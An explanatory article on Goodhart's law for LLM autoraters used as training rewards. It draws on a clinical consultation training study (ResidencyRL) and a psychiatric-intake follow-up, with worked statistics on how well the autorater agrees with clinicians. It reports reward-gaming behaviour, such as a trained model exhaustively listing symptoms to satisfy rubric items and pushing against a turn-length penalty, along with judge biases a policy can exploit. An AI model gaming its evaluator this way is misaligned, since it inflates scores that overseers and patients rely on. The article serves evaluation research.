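# Goodhart's law in LLM-based evaluators: what happens to an autorater's validity when its score becomes a training reward

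## What is an autorater, and what changes when its score becomes a reward?

An autorater is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that scores the outputs of other language models, usually against written criteria. Many papers call it an LLM judge. Developers turned to autoraters because free text, such as a page of medical advice, has no answer key like that of a multiple-choice exam, and expert readers are slow and expensive. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026) describes autoraters in health care as more realistic than closed exam questions and easier to run at scale than expert review.

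A developer can use the resulting score to measure how good a model is, or as a reward in training, which changes the model in whatever direction raises the score. Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, holds roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Applied to autoraters, it implies that training on a score may make that score a worse measure of the model's quality.

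### How an autorater works

The developer writes a prompt that contains the task, the output to be scored and a rubric (the written scoring criteria and scale). The autorater returns a number, often with a short justification. A rubric for a medical answer might have separate items for whether the answer agrees with established guidelines, whether it omits a warning sign, and whether a lay reader could act on the advice. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list dimensions of this sort and suggest turning each into a single statement rated on a Likert scale, which commonly runs from 1 to 5. The developer can then average or weight the item scores to get one number.

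Some developers have the autorater score one output at a time. Others use pairwise comparison, in which the autorater picks the better of two outputs. This avoids having to define what separates a 3 from a 4, but it doesn't show whether either output is good.

The prompt may also include a reference, such as the correct diagnosis or a model answer. The autorater can then do much of its work by comparing the response with the reference, instead of having to work out the right answer itself. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) surveys the research on automatic scoring and reports that scoring without a reference has improved a good deal but still does worse than scoring with one. The clinical autorater in *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) has the true case in its prompt. A reference helps only with what it covers. The autorater can use the correct diagnosis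 to check whether the model found the disease, but not whether it spoke to the patient tactfully.

A careful rubric doesn't guarantee that the scores follow it. Gehrmann cites two studies in which the amount of detail in the prompt made little difference to a judge's performance, and infers that the models rely too heavily on ideas of quality they learned in training.

### Reward models and metrics

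A reward model does a similar job by another route. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a model on those choices to give the preferred output the higher number. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two numbers fixes the predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

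P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%. This kind of reward model learns its criteria from human choices and stores them in its weights, while an autorater is typically a general language model that receives its criteria in the prompt.

Reward models score outputs to produce a training signal, while evaluation metrics, including autoraters, score outputs to monitor a system. Gehrmann argues that this distinction matters less than the research literature suggests. Both assign a text a number that should agree with human judgment, and both fail in the same ways. Yet in a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than a tenth of citations crossed from one field to the other. The method is crude, since it sorts cited papers by keywords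 in their titles and abstracts, but the gap it finds is large.

Two small experiments suggest that the separation has a downside. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric that is tiny by current standards, on a set of difficult translation pairs built to test reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, but it fell far behind on Chinese to English (59% against 77%). The other experiment tested how well models judge whether a source article supports its summary. A specialised model trained on such judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with the human answers, while the best prompted language model reached 0.50.

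Citing Goodhart's law, Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods but not use a metric and a reward model as substitutes for each other.

### Validity, reliability and bias

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which scoring the same output again, with the same rater or a different one, gives the same result. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because autoraters can agree by making the same mistakes, as Gehrmann's summary experiment shows. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries, whereas human annotators had agreed with one another on only 73%. Yet each model matched the human label no more than about 74% of the time. Since the verdict was either yes or no, these figures imply that both models disagreed with the human label on at least a fifth of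 the summaries.

The human labels may be wrong in some of those cases, and medicine has the same problem. Researchers check an autorater against a gold standard, a more trusted measure such as expert ratings or verified answers. But Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians rating the same material commonly diverge by 30 to 40% or more. An autorater that disagrees with one physician is therefore not necessarily wrong, and any judgment of its validity has to account for how much the experts disagree with each other.

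Bias is error that runs in one direction, so it doesn't shrink as random error does when a developer averages over more cases. Researchers have documented several biases in language-model judges and reward models: higher scores for longer answers, for confident-sounding answers, for style over content, and for whichever output is in a favoured position in a comparison. Another is self-preference, in which a judge gives higher scores to text from its own model. Partly for such reasons, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say the autorater should preferably come from a different model family than the system it scores.

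### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number called a reward for the result, and shifts towards what earned higher rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how this applies to text. The language model is the policy, the rule for choosing what to do. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For example, starting from "The color of the sky", the policy may add "is" and then "blue". Only the reward is not well defined. The rules of a board game determine who has won, but no such rule exists for most text, so developers have to construct a reward from data. An autorater can provide that reward. The model is called the base model before this training and the trained model afterwards.

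A single score for a whole answer is hard to learn from. Is 3.8 good? On a difficult case it may be excellent, on an easy one poor. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which Liévin and colleagues used for their clinical model, deals with this by comparison. For each case the policy produces a group of K outputs, and the autorater scores them all. Each output i then receives an "advantage" A_i, computed from its reward r_i:

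A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_K)) / std(r_1, …, r_K)

An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four answers to one case score 3, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 4.8, 4.9, 4.9 and 5.0 would give the same advantages, because the formula keeps only the relative sizes of the differences between scores. This has two consequences for a biased autorater.

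The first consequence is that a uniform error does no harm when the score is used as a reward in GRPO. If the autorater marks every answer half a point too high, the mean also rises by half a point and the error cancels, though the scores would still mislead anyone who read them as absolute grades. The second is that a bias too small to matter in a published comparison can steer the policy. If four answers are equally good and the autorater gives the longest one an extra tenth of a point, that tenth becomes the entire training signal for the group. The same thing happens at every step where the answers don't differ in quality.

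Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of pressure without training the model. The model generates n outputs for a case, the autorater scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This raises the average score of the outputs that are kept. The procedure is convenient for experiments because there is no selection when n is 1, and raising n increases the pressure gradually.

With either procedure, the outputs are no longer independent of the autorater's errors. When a developer only measures a model, overrated answers appear at whatever rate the model happens to produce them. Under optimisation, overrated answers earn high rewards along with the good ones, and the procedure can separate the two only by their scores. How much this weakens the link between score and quality depends on the mathematical properties of the errors. The observation that optimisation can weaken this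 link predates language models.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Takeda and Ueda quote this from page 116 of the 1975 text in their paper on the velocity of money in Japan.

The regularities linked measures of the money supply to the rest of the economy, and central banks had chosen some of those measures as targets. In a first-person account reproduced on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that some weakening of these links was to be expected after the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that had become targets. He says he meant the line as a humorous aside.

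Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had reached a similar conclusion through his work on evaluating public programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), which he had presented in an earlier version in 1974, proposes that the more heavily decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It included police departments that failed to record complaints when under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, and Soviet factories that made the heaviest nails they could when their targets were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number.

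The sentence that people usually quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell. Her paper on the audit of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), examines what happens to institutions under constant assessment, a subject closer to Campbell's than to Goodhart's. Gehrmann and many others credit the sentence to Goodhart.

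### Three claims under one name

These formulations are not equivalent, and writers on AI use "Goodhart's law" for at least three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that, among the trained model's outputs, a higher score no longer goes with better quality. This is the closest to what Goodhart said, because he described the collapse of a statistical relationship. To test it, researchers have experts rate a sample of the trained model's outputs and check whether the autorater's scores still correlate with the experts' ratings.

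A different claim is that the score overstates quality. If an autorater's average score for a model rises from 3.9 to 4.5 during training, while physicians' ratings of the same outputs rise from 3.9 to 4.1, the model has improved, but the autorater's score has risen three times as much as the physicians' ratings. Campbell describes a similar case in Texarkana, where contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to particular items on it. The pupils may well have learned something, but their scores could not show how much. One can check for overstatement by comparing the gain in score with the gain in expert ratings, case by case if possible.

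The most serious claim is that quality falls while the score rises. Campbell reports that when an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in work, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. This made the service worse without lowering the count. Showing such a decline in a model requires experts to rate the base model and the trained model on the same cases and find the trained model worse.

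These claims are not equivalent. If an autorater adds the same 0.4 points to every output of the trained model, it overstates quality but still ranks those outputs correctly. If it gives every output a 5, and the outputs deserve nearly that on average, it has stopped tracking quality but overstates it only slightly. A fall in quality under a rising score implies overstatement, but overstatement does not imply that quality has fallen. Strathern's sentence, taken literally, is not about whether quality falls.

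The consequences for a developer also depend on how the score fails. If it overstates a gain, the model may still have improved, and expert ratings can correct the figure. If it no longer tracks quality, further training on it can't be expected to make the model better. If quality has fallen, the base model is a better choice for release than the trained one.

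## How was a clinical model trained against an autorater, and what did it gain?

In August 2026, Liévin and colleagues at Google published ResidencyRL, a method for training a language model to conduct medical consultations by text, with an autorater's score as the reward. The model plays a doctor who interviews a simulated patient, settles on a diagnosis and treatment plan, and writes up the visit. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patients and was also the starting point for the doctor. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the cases and graded the consultations, so the autorater came from the same model family as the doctor.

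### From a generated case to a score

A program draws the patient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and personality from distributions meant to resemble the United States population, along with one of 81 reasons for seeking care, such as back pain or a prescription refill. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes a full case around these details, including the symptoms, medical history, medications, true diagnosis and differential diagnosis (a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms). The findings draw on DDXPlus, a public dataset that links symptoms to diseases. A language model then checks each case for contradictions and accepts, corrects or rejects it.

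Of the 57,453 training cases, 49,870 are ordinary telehealth visits. In another 5,000, the diagnosis depends on a fact the patient reveals only in answer to a specific question. The remaining 2,583 are adversarial cases, in which the patient may, for example, play down an emergency or push for an unsafe treatment.

One of the published cases concerns Wendi, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips who suspects an allergy. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this kind of swelling. The simulated patient is allowed to mention the drug only if the doctor specifically asks for the name or class of her blood pressure medication. In the example transcript, the model asks whether she takes anything for her blood pressure, then asks for the exact name. It correctly diagnoses a reaction to lisinopril and sends her to emergency care.

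The simulated patient has instructions to keep its replies under about 50 words, use vocabulary that suits the patient's health literacy, and answer only the first question when the doctor asks several at once. It has no access to the rubric, the doctor's reasoning or the documents the doctor submits, so it can't accidentally confirm a guess.

At the end of the visit, the model submits its diagnosis, the differential, the urgency of the case, a management plan, a summary for the patient and a clinical note. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades these documents together with the transcript. Liévin and colleagues divided the rubric into eight groups of criteria and scored each group in a separate autorater call, so that the call grading the clinical note doesn't also have to judge empathy. They cite research on human raters that found scoring criteria separately gives more consistent results than a single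 overall judgment.

The grades are then combined into one number, which GRPO compares across several consultations for the same case. A consultation can include up to 60 turns of dialogue and eight tool calls, which the model uses to submit its documents, but the whole sequence receives a single reward. If the model asks an excellent question in a consultation that scores below average, the update makes that question less likely too. Training relies on many repetitions to separate the useful actions from the rest.

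### The reward formula

The reward R is a primary score minus penalties, and it ranges from −3 to 3:

R = R_primary − R_penalty

R_primary = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 intake + 1/9 style)

"Intake" covers how thoroughly the doctor asked about symptoms, medications, past illnesses, habits and exposures. The autorater grades 25 of the 26 axes (individual rubric items) from 1 to 5 and the other as pass or fail. A grade s becomes (s − 1)/4, so 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. Each dimension's score is the weighted mean of its axes.

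Raising the score on an axis by one point, say from 3 to 4, therefore adds a quarter of the most that axis can contribute to the reward. Diagnosis has a single axis, so a point there adds 3 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 0.167. Documentation has nine axes of equal weight, so a point on one of them adds 3 × 1/9 × 1/9 × 1/4 = 0.009, one-eighteenth as much as a point on diagnosis.

| Dimension | Weight | Number of axes | Reward for one more point on one axis |
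|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Management | 3/9 | 6 | 0.025 to 0.075 |
| Intake | 1/9 | 4 | 0.021 |
| Communication | 1/9 | 3 | 0.028 |
| Documentation | 1/9 | 9 | 0.009 |
| Style | 1/9 | 3 | 0.042 for natural questioning, 0.021 for the conclusion; a pass for not repeating questions adds 0.083 |

The overall quality of the plan has the highest weight of the management axes, at 0.075 per point, and can contribute up to 0.3, a tenth of the maximum primary score. Because it calls for a holistic judgment, it seems to bring back some of the dependence on overall impressions that the separate criteria were meant to reduce.

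The penalties cover serious errors and technical failures. The model loses 2 points each for inventing parts of the patient's history and for disclosing to the patient a management plan intended for clinicians. It loses 3 for recommending a contraindicated treatment, one that is unsafe for this patient. In adversarial cases it also loses 2 points for leaving out a mandatory screening question, and 3 for missing a warning sign or assigning too low an urgency. The primary score can't exceed 3, so one contraindicated treatment cancels out an otherwise perfect consultation. The total penalty is also capped at 3, so a model that has recommended a contraindicated treatment loses no more points if it also misses a warning sign.

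### The penalty on long conversations

The formula rewards thorough questioning but does not directly penalize each question. Liévin and colleagues report that, without a control on length, the model "defaults to exhaustive symptom enumeration" instead of asking questions that test a hypothesis. This is expected given the intake criteria, since a doctor who asks about everything will cover whatever the rubric checks, whether or not the questions suit the patient.

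They therefore added a penalty that starts at 0.1 when a conversation reaches 30 turns and rises to 1.0 at 40. Over that range, each extra turn lowers the reward by 0.09 on average, more than four times what a point on an intake axis adds. Two extra turns subtract slightly more than a point on diagnosis adds. Past 30 turns, more questions raise the reward only if they greatly improve the diagnosis or the plan, or prevent a serious error.

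The penalty limited the length of conversations but didn't stop them from growing. The median rose from about 18 turns to 23 by training step 100, and the longest typical conversations went from 24 turns to 32. Liévin and colleagues describe the model as consistently pushing against the limit. They give no figures for a run without the penalty, so how much questioning the penalty prevented is unknown.

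Conversation length in simulation can also be a poor guide to length with people. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) built on the same method to train a model for psychiatric interviews. When psychiatrists played the patients and there was no turn limit, the trained model took a median of 60 turns, against 8 for its base model. With simulated patients it took 16, while the base model still took 8. The two settings used different interfaces, and the researchers didn't separate the effect of the interface from that of the patient.

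In a separate review of cancer cases from ResidencyRL, oncologists noticed that the trained model often asked several questions in one turn. They considered the questions clinically relevant but thought they might overwhelm a patient facing a possible cancer diagnosis and lead to less complete answers. The turn penalty may explain this, because it counts turns rather than questions. A model that puts three questions into one message can ask more before the penalty begins.

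This is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. The base model also packed questions together, and in one published consultation it put three numbered questions about symptoms in a single message. Packing should also be less useful because the simulated patient is instructed to answer only the first question. In Wendi's consultation, the doctor asks in one message whether she could be pregnant and whether she has other chronic conditions. She answers only about pregnancy, and the doctor moves on. It matters a good deal here whether the autorater gives credit for unanswered questions, but Liévin and colleagues don't examine this. One could test the conjecture by training a second model without the penalty and comparing the number of questions per turn.

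### What improved during training

The dimensions of the reward improved at very different rates. Documentation plateaued almost immediately. Diagnosis and management started high and rose steadily. Intake started lowest and rose fastest, with most of the improvement in the first 75 steps. Communication improved slowly and was still rising when training ended.

The weights alone can't explain this order, since intake has only a third of management's weight. GRPO is a plausible explanation, because only differences within a group affect the update. Intake grades probably varied more than documentation grades, since one consultation might include a question about travel or work that another left out. A model can also easily learn to ask such questions.

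Liévin and colleagues tested whether the base model could reach the same scores by following good examples. They placed five complete consultations in its prompt, drawn from the top 10% of those produced during training. On a scale from 0 to 1, its intake score rose from 0.40 to 0.52, compared with 0.62 for the trained model. Its management quality score rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the trained model. The base model with examples also held longer conversations than either the trained model or the base model without examples, averaging 22.3 turns against the trained model's 19.9. It seems to have learned to ask more questions without getting the full benefit in score. The training autorater did the grading, so this experiment shows only that training raised the autorater's score more than examples did.

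### Results on the training rubric

Liévin and colleagues ran several evaluations that differ in how much they share with the reward. The one most similar to training uses 200 new telehealth cases and 200 new adversarial ones from the same generator, graded with the same rubric and autorater. In the telehealth cases, the average grade for overall management rose from 3.98 to 4.52. The grade for asking about social history and lifestyle doubled from 1.31 to 2.64, which is still below the middle of the scale.

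Diagnosis improved much less. The share of telehealth consultations with a diagnostic grade of at least 4 went from 86.4% to 88.4%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. In adversarial cases, the share rose from 81.0% to 88.0%.

The safety results in the adversarial cases are mixed. The trained model missed a critical question in 43.5% of them, down from 65.5%, and a warning sign in 31.5%, down from 45.5%. But it assigned too low an urgency in 4.5% of them, compared with 4.0% before training, even though this error carries the maximum penalty. The base model rarely made this error, so training had few failures to correct.

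Liévin and colleagues say these results mainly show that the model learned to optimise its training signal. They treat the other evaluations as their main evidence.

### New rubrics, same grader

AMIE Mx is a benchmark from earlier Google work, with 120 simulated patients who each make three visits. It uses 60 criteria in six categories instead of the training rubric, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is again the grader. The trained model scored 88.4% for management reasoning, against 80.1% for the base model, and 92.2% for patient communication, against 83.7%. Gains in guideline adherence, recall of earlier visits and clinical skills were smaller but statistically significant. In the sixth category, diagnosis and management, the scores were almost equal, at 90.7% and 90.4%.

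The oncology evaluation tested the models on a specialty absent from training, using 300 cases written by clinicians. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each model's work with management plans by specialists. The trained model had the higher overall score in 42.9% of cases and the base model in 18.6%; they tied in the rest. The trained model did better on completeness, accuracy and whether the recommendations were specific enough to act on. The models did not differ significantly in safety and triage, or in how well they used the details of the case.

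These results make it unlikely that the model learned only to satisfy the wording of the training rubric. They are weaker evidence that the care itself improved, because Gemini 3.1 Pro may overrate a certain style of writing or questioning under any rubric. If the model learned that style in training, its scores would rise on both tests.

### Diagnostic accuracy on outside benchmarks

AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD depend less on an autorater's impression because they score whether the model reached the correct diagnosis. They also share no training data or patient simulator with ResidencyRL. On AgentClinic, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on 215 cases derived from medical exam questions (p = 0.176) and from 53.5% to 60.0% on 200 cases derived from hospital records (p = 0.079). Neither difference is statistically significant.

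CRAFT-MD is larger, with 1,273 cases. Each case can be presented as a complete written summary or as an interview with a simulated patient, and the model may choose from a list of diagnoses or name one itself. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.8% when the model had to conduct the interview and name the diagnosis, but fell from 94.2% to 93.7% when it received the full summary and a list of options.

Liévin and colleagues say that no individual gain on CRAFT-MD was statistically significant, and they report no p-values for this benchmark. Their conclusion may be too cautious for the interview result, because its two 95% confidence intervals (55.9–60.3% and 60.1–65.5%) barely overlap, and a difference of that size would often be significant in a direct test.

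They interpret the overall pattern as a sign that the model became better at gathering information. The interview result fits this, but accuracy also rose by 3.2 percentage points when the model read a full summary and named the diagnosis itself. The model asked no questions in that test, so better interviewing can't be the whole explanation.

The trained model did better on six of the seven accuracy measures on these benchmarks, which suggests a modest real improvement in diagnosis. This improvement is much smaller than the gains in intake and management on the training rubric. The two results are compatible, because a more thorough consultation often ends in the same diagnosis.

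### Blinded physicians

In the evaluation least like the training reward, board-certified physicians judged the models instead of the autorater. They compared pairs of consultations, one from each model, in random order and without knowing which model had produced which. Other clinicians had designed the cases. Both models ran inside a system of prompts, tools and workflows that engineers had tuned for the base model, which should have made it harder for the trained model to show an advantage.

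The physicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of 97 cases, preferred the base model in 10.3%, and had no preference in 2.1%. Its advantage was largest for completeness of information gathering, where the training scores had also risen most.

In one published example, a 64-year-old man reported two episodes that morning in which he couldn't speak well, a possible sign of an impending stroke. The base model asked its three numbered questions and ended the conversation. Its clinical note then listed high blood pressure, diabetes and medications for both, none of which the patient had mentioned. The trained model asked questions over about ten turns and learned that he had both conditions and that his father had died of a stroke. The reviewing physician judged its history and plan better, but wondered whether a patient in an emergency should be sent to hospital at once instead.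 Liévin and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such differences occur.

The physicians' preferences are the strongest evidence that training improved the model, because they played no part in the reward. But the patients were simulated, and a preference for one consultation over another doesn't show that either would be good enough for a real patient.

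In their discussion of limitations, Liévin and colleagues write that "the autorater illustrates a form of Goodhart's law" because its scores are biased towards the trained model and several of its metrics are close to the top of the scale. Both are faults in the measurement, but the physicians' preferences suggest that the consultations themselves improved. They add that the run was short, which leaves open how far training on this kind of reward can go.

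## How closely do autoraters agree with clinicians?

Physicians and the autorater both rated ResidencyRL's trained model above its base model. But two raters can agree on which model is better overall and still disagree about many individual consultations. When the score is a reward, agreement on individual consultations matters most, because GRPO learns by comparing them.

### What each measure answers

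Researchers use several statistics to measure agreement, and these can give very different impressions of the same data.

Rank correlation answers whether two raters put the cases in the same order. The usual version is Spearman's ρ. The researcher ranks the cases by the autorater's scores, ranks them again by the clinicians' scores, and compares each case's two positions. With n cases and no ties,

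ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a case's two positions. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. Since only the order counts, an autorater that marks everything a full point too high can still have a ρ of 1.

Correlation of deltas measures how closely the autorater and the clinicians agree on which cases improved most. For each case, the researcher subtracts the base model's score from the trained model's score, separately for each rater, and then correlates the differences between raters. The result is usually lower than the correlation between raters' scores for a single model. One reason is that hard cases lower every rater's scores, which raises the single-model correlation, and the subtraction removes much of this shared effect. Another is that each delta contains the random error of two scores.

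Raw agreement, the share of cases in which both raters give the same verdict, depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If physicians approve 95 of 100 treatment plans, an autorater that approves all 100 without reading them has 95% raw agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall rates of each verdict but gave the verdicts independently. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

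Any of these figures is hard to interpret without knowing how closely clinicians agree with each other. Suppose an autorater's ranking of a set of consultations correlates with one psychiatrist's at a ρ of 0.58. The autorater is about as good as a second psychiatrist if the two psychiatrists reach 0.6 with each other, but much worse if they reach 0.9. Measuring agreement between clinicians requires at least two of them to rate the same outputs independently, which doubles the most expensive part of the study.

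### The psychiatric-intake study

The psychiatric study by Schmidgall and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence, because they measured agreement on outputs from both the base model and the trained model. They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, using rewards from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the autorater they compared with psychiatrists.

The test had 60 matched pairs of consultations. In each pair, a psychiatrist played the same patient for both models, in random order and 48 hours apart, without knowing which model was which. A role sheet set out which facts the patient volunteers, which the patient gives only in answer to a specific question, and which the patient withholds until the interviewer has earned some trust. One published case from the wider set of scenarios is a 27-year-old software developer whose employer has demanded psychiatric clearance. His mania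 is caused by a high dose of prednisone, a steroid he takes for asthma. He mentions when he started it only after the interviewer has acknowledged his frustration and explained why the question matters.

Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients, and a separate panel of 15 graded the transcripts. The researchers removed formatting and turn counts, and the graders didn't know that the transcripts came in pairs. The graders had practised on five pilot transcripts and discussed their scores in a 90-minute video call. They rated 18 items on clinical skills, adapted from an examination of the Royal College of Physicians, and four on the differential diagnosis. The trained model received a higher total than the base model in 46 of the 60 pairs. On the clinical-skills items, scored out of 5 with 3 meaning "satisfactory", the trained model averaged 3.04 and the base model 2.32.

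The autorater then graded the same 120 transcripts, but its rubric differed from the psychiatrists'. Management of the patient's condition makes up 3/11 of the autorater's score, but at most two of the psychiatrists' 22 items deal with it. The autorater's score also includes the quality of the clinical note, which none of the psychiatrists' items covered. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if both applied their criteria perfectly.

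Only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, and the two transcripts in a pair went to different psychiatrists. A psychiatrist's "preference" in this study therefore compares totals from two people. If a strict grader received the trained model's transcript and a lenient grader received the base model's, the base model could score higher for that reason alone.

The design also doesn't show how well the psychiatrists agree with each other. Schmidgall and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.963 for the clinical-skills items, but this only shows that a psychiatrist who gives a high rating on one item tends to give high ratings on the others. They note that a value this high may reflect a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer.

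The psychiatrists who played the patients also gave ratings, but on different questions. They rated the trained model higher on four items about empathy and the patient's welfare (3.18 against 2.63). On a broader questionnaire about the consultation, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (3.01 against 2.79). An autorater's agreement with clinicians therefore depends on which clinicians give the ratings and what they are asked to rate.

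### Moderate correlation

The correlations between the autorater and the grading panel were as follows.

| Scores compared | Spearman's ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's 60 transcripts | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| Base model's 60 transcripts | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Deltas for the 60 pairs | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| All 120 transcripts together | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.76 |

The correlation across all 120 transcripts is the highest, but it is the least useful for judging individual consultations. Both raters gave the trained model higher scores on average, and that difference alone creates a correlation when the two sets of transcripts are combined.

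If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a ρ of 0.58 means that the autorater and a psychiatrist would put two randomly chosen consultations by the trained model in the same order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For deltas, where ρ is 0.40, they would agree on the order about 64% of the time.

The true agreement is probably better than this, because noise in the psychiatrists' ratings lowers the correlation. In classical test theory, the observed correlation equals the correlation between the underlying judgments multiplied by the square root of the product of the two raters' reliabilities. Suppose the autorater's reliability is 0.9. An observed correlation of 0.58 then corresponds to an underlying correlation of about 0.79 if a single psychiatrist's reliability is 0.6, but only 0.64 if it is 0.9. We can't tell which is closer to the truth, because no transcript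 was rated twice. This noise affects the deltas more, because each one combines the ratings of two psychiatrists.

The conditions favoured agreement, because the autorater and the psychiatrists were both given the correct diagnosis and treatment plan for each case.

One version of Goodhart's law holds that, after training, a higher score no longer goes with better quality. There is no sign of that here, as the autorater ranked the trained model's consultations about as well as the base model's (its agreement with clinicians was 0.57 for one and 0.58 for the other). This is evidence against such a breakdown in this training run, but with only 60 cases per model, a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 could easily have gone unnoticed. A narrower range of scores in one of the two groups would also affect the comparison.

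### Negative kappa

Agreement looks much worse when the question is which transcript in a pair was better.

| | Psychiatrists favoured trained model | Psychiatrists favoured base model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorater favoured trained model | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| Autorater favoured base model | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 14 | 60 |

The two agreed in 41 of 60 pairs, or 68.3%. To find the agreement expected by chance, one multiplies their rates for each verdict and adds the results:

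p_e = (55/60 × 46/60) + (5/60 × 14/60) = 0.703 + 0.019 = 0.722

κ = (0.683 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = −0.14

The autorater did slightly worse than chance. It also did worse than a rule that always picks the trained model, which would have matched the psychiatrists in 46 pairs, or 76.7%. The autorater chose differently from that rule in five pairs, and its choice disagreed with the psychiatrists' scores in all five.

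The kappa of −0.14 is compatible with no agreement beyond chance, or with a little, so it doesn't show that the autorater tends to choose the wrong transcript. There were 41 agreements and chance predicts about 43.3, a shortfall of just over two pairs. With these totals, −0.14 is the lowest kappa possible, because there were no pairs in which both raters favoured the base model. Two raters choosing independently, with the same totals, would also produce no such pairs about one time in four.

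Kappa also could not have exceeded 0.46. The autorater favoured the base model in only five pairs and the psychiatrists did so in 14, so they had to disagree in at least nine pairs, even if all five of the autorater's choices were among the psychiatrists' 14.

Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, treats such lopsided totals differently. Schmidgall and colleagues obtained an AC1 of 0.93 when they measured how well psychiatrists agreed in checking the scenarios, where 96.2% of the checks resulted in a pass. AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' rates for one of the verdicts. For the 60 pairs, this gives a chance agreement of 27% and an AC1 of 0.57. Picking the trained model every time would give an AC1 of 0.71, so 0.57 is no reason to trust the autorater's choices.

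### How both results can hold

The correlations of 0.57 and 0.58 measure how closely autoraters and clinicians agree on the ranking of different cases handled by the same model, while kappa measures their agreement on which model did better on the same case. An autorater could be good at telling which of a model's interviews went well and still be poor at choosing between the two models.

The correlation of deltas is harder to reconcile with a negative kappa, because both involve comparing the models on each case. But the correlation uses the order of the deltas, while kappa uses only whether each delta is above or below zero. Here is an invented example with six cases.

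| Case | Psychiatrists' delta | Autorater's delta |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| E | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| F | +0.9 | +1.0 |

The autorater and the psychiatrists rank the cases in very similar orders (ρ = 0.83), but they agree on which model is better in only three of the six cases (D, E and F). Chance agreement would be 61%, so kappa is −0.29. In cases A and B, the autorater's deltas are correctly small, but they are positive where the psychiatrists' are negative.

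Something similar probably happened in the psychiatric study, where the autorater also found a larger standardised gain from training than the psychiatrists did. Its deltas gave some information about where the trained model had improved most, but their signs gave almost none because nearly all were positive.

### What changes when the patient is simulated

The comparison so far used conversations with human patients, but during training the autorater graded conversations with a simulated patient. Its agreement with psychiatrists may therefore overstate the quality of the reward.

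Schmidgall and colleagues ran four simulated conversations per case and model, averaged the autorater's scores, and compared them with the psychiatrists' ratings of the human conversations. The correlation fell to 0.35 for the base model and 0.21 for the trained model. For the change in score from the base model to the trained model on each case, it was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.35. The simulation therefore gave almost no information about which cases had improved most by the psychiatrists' ratings.

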